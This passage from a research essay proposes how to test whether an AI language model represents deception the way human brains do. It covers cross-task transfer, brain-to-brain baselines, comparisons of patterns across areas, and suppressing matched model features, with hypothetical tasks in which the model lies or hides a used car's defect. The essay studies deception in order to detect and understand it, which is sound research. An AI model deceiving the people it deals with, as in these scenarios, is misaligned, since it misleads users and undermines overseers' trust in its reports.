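Researchers should then test the regression on a different task without refitting it, because a new fit could pick up whatever else accompanies deception in that task. For example, participants and the model could each try to sell a used car with a hidden defect. If the regression had relied on the phrase "option A" or on the layout of the payoffs, it would fail here, because the car sale has neither. The regression could still be detecting self-interest, which both tasks involve, so the car sale also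 needs an honest control in which the seller discloses the defect and asks for a high price.

Transfer to similar material is much weaker evidence. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* reports that language models predicted brain activity during stories in Mandarin, English and French. Word meanings are much the same in all three languages, which could explain that success. Evidence of transfer is also scarce for deception. *Loss contexts enhance dorsolateral prefrontal interpersonal neural synchrony*, a study of pairs of people during deceptive recommendations, notes that the usual analyses reveal little about whether a link between brain and behaviour generalises across contexts.

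An overall brain score could carry over from one task to the other just because both involve reading and choosing. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, developed a score that uses only the information relevant to a decision. For each system, they found the direction in its activity that best separated two categories of picture, such as boats and cars, and located every picture along that direction. Within each category, they then correlated the pictures' positions in one system with their positions in the other. After a correction for noise, the correlation between two monkeys was about 0.57, while correlations between monkeys and 43 vision models averaged 0.29.

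For deception, the direction would separate lies from truths. The researcher would then check whether the lies with the strongest signal in people also have the strongest signal in the model. Looking only at lies makes the test stricter, because a model can't score well just by distinguishing lies from truths. But the monkey data were averages over 50 viewings of each picture, and researchers can't repeat a lie that way.

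### How well does one brain predict another?

Even a good model of human deception would not predict a person's brain activity perfectly, because people's brains differ. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using those differences as a baseline. Researchers measure how much each person's brain activity differs from every other person's, then how much the model's activity differs from each person's. The model passes if it differs from people no more than they differ from one another. The full test also requires the model to behave like people, which here would mean deceiving in similar circumstances.

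Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the car sale another person's brain activity predicts a participant's deception signal with a correlation of 0.12. A model would capture most of what people have in common if it reached 0.10, even though that score looks low, but not if it reached only 0.02.

The baseline can be too easy to reach. A model passes if researchers find no systematic difference, and a small, noisy study often finds none. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that poor data can make the test too lenient. Researchers could guard against this by deciding beforehand how large a gap they would accept, then collecting enough data to rule out a larger one. Differences in strategy also lower the baseline. If one participant bluffs and another misleads with the truth, their brain activity may have little in common. Comparing people who deceived in the same way would be fairer.

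Vision research shows why a convincing test needs more than the between-person baseline. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 models with recordings of ten people watching short videos. Under linear prediction, the best models equalled or beat the baseline in almost all visual areas, even though they differed widely in design and training. The team therefore also compared patterns across areas. One person's recordings from a visual area resemble another person's from the same area, and resemble those from other areas to varying degrees. This profile was very stable between people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it. In a deception study, a model layer that matched the right temporo-parietal junction would also have to resemble other brain areas to the same degrees as another person's right temporo-parietal junction does.

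Researchers also have to check that a genuine match could pass. Jia did this by replacing the AI model with a second brain recording. In one dataset, recordings from repeated sessions passed a test of such patterns, but in another, recordings from different people did not. When two human brains fail the test, an AI model's failure on the same data is very weak evidence of a mismatch.

### Changing the matched feature

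A match between brain and model activity would still not show that the model uses that activity to deceive. Höfling and colleagues note that researchers rarely run rigorous causal tests of claims about brain-like models, although the models are easy to manipulate.

Researchers should write down their predictions before they change anything. If the matched feature represents deception, suppressing it should make the model lie less in both plain and coded rounds and hide fewer defects in the car sale. The model should still make selfish requests, use the code correctly and bargain competently. For instance, lies might fall from 60% of rounds to 20% while selfish requests stay at 70%. If selfish requests fell just as much, the feature would be more likely to represent self-interest. If the model became worse at everything, the drop in lying would be uninformative. Researchers should also suppress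 other features of similar strength for comparison. Strengthening the matched feature should increase deception.

This differs from mechanism stripping, Jia's term for removing a feature from the regression and recalculating the brain score. Mechanism stripping shows what the score depends on but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

### The same test for goals and values

For long-term goals, participants could work on a large construction in a video game over several days. Researchers would interrupt them, wait until the next day, and then take away the tool they were using. In the control condition, participants would make the same moves for the same pay by following step-by-step instructions, so they would not need to keep the aim in mind. Researchers would fit the mapping before the interruption and test it after participants changed their method. Suppressing the matched feature in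 an AI agent should make the agent less likely to resume the project, without making it worse at individual steps.

A convincing test of values would look for the same value in different situations where acting on it costs money. To study honesty, researchers could give participants the chance to return an overpayment, admit a mistake that loses them a bonus, or correct a buyer's false belief. In the control condition, participants would give up the same amount of money for something unrelated to honesty, such as skipping a boring task. A mapping fitted in one situation should work in the others, and the signal should help predict who stays honest as the cost rises.

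### What exists and what is missing

Most parts of the deception test exist separately:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen lies and a control with equal payoffs | 33 people, 40 main rounds per game (Lee and colleagues) | A lasting audience and a risk of discovery |
| Misleading with the truth | Two fMRI experiments (*The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*; Zheltyakova and colleagues) | A control for self-interest |
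| Bluffing over many rounds | 76 buyers (Luo and colleagues) | A control with equal payoffs |
| Transfer between deception tasks | Instructed to chosen lies, 21 people (Feng and colleagues) | Transfer between two interactive games |
| Changing a model's features | Established methods | A feature matched to a human deception signal |

The recordings from Lee and colleagues are public, so a pilot study could begin without new scans. Researchers could estimate how well one sender's brain activity predicts another's, and check whether adding a language model improves on predictions from the sums of money and button presses alone. The 33 participants played 2,640 main rounds across the two games, but brain activity in a single round identified lies barely better than chance, so the pilot would be more useful for estimating how much data a full study needs than for deciding whether a model shares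 the concept.

### Results that would count against a shared concept

Researchers should decide in advance which results would count as failure, and should not let a high score on one part of the test make up for failing another. Jia used a rule of this kind for language models.

The strongest evidence against a shared concept would be a deception signal that can be predicted across tasks from other people's brains but not from the model. Suppose one person's brain activity predicts another's deception signal in both the message game and the car sale. The AI model also deceives its opponents in both, but the mapping from its activity to the human signal works only in the task where researchers fitted it. This would suggest that people share something when they deceive that the model either lacks or represents in a form the mapping can't capture.

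Other results would count only against the matched feature. If the feature responded to coded truths as strongly as to plain lies, it would represent false words rather than deception. If suppressing it left the model's deception unchanged, the model would not depend on it to deceive, although another feature might still represent deception.

If the human signal failed to carry over from the message game to the car sale, the study could not show whether the model shares the concept. Campbell and Fiske list three reasons why two measures of a construct might disagree: neither measure works, only one works, or the construct isn't a single thing. Bluffing about a payoff and hiding a defect in a car are both deception, but they might have little in common in the brain. In that case, an AI model would have no single human pattern to match, and researchers would have to test each kind of deception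 separately.
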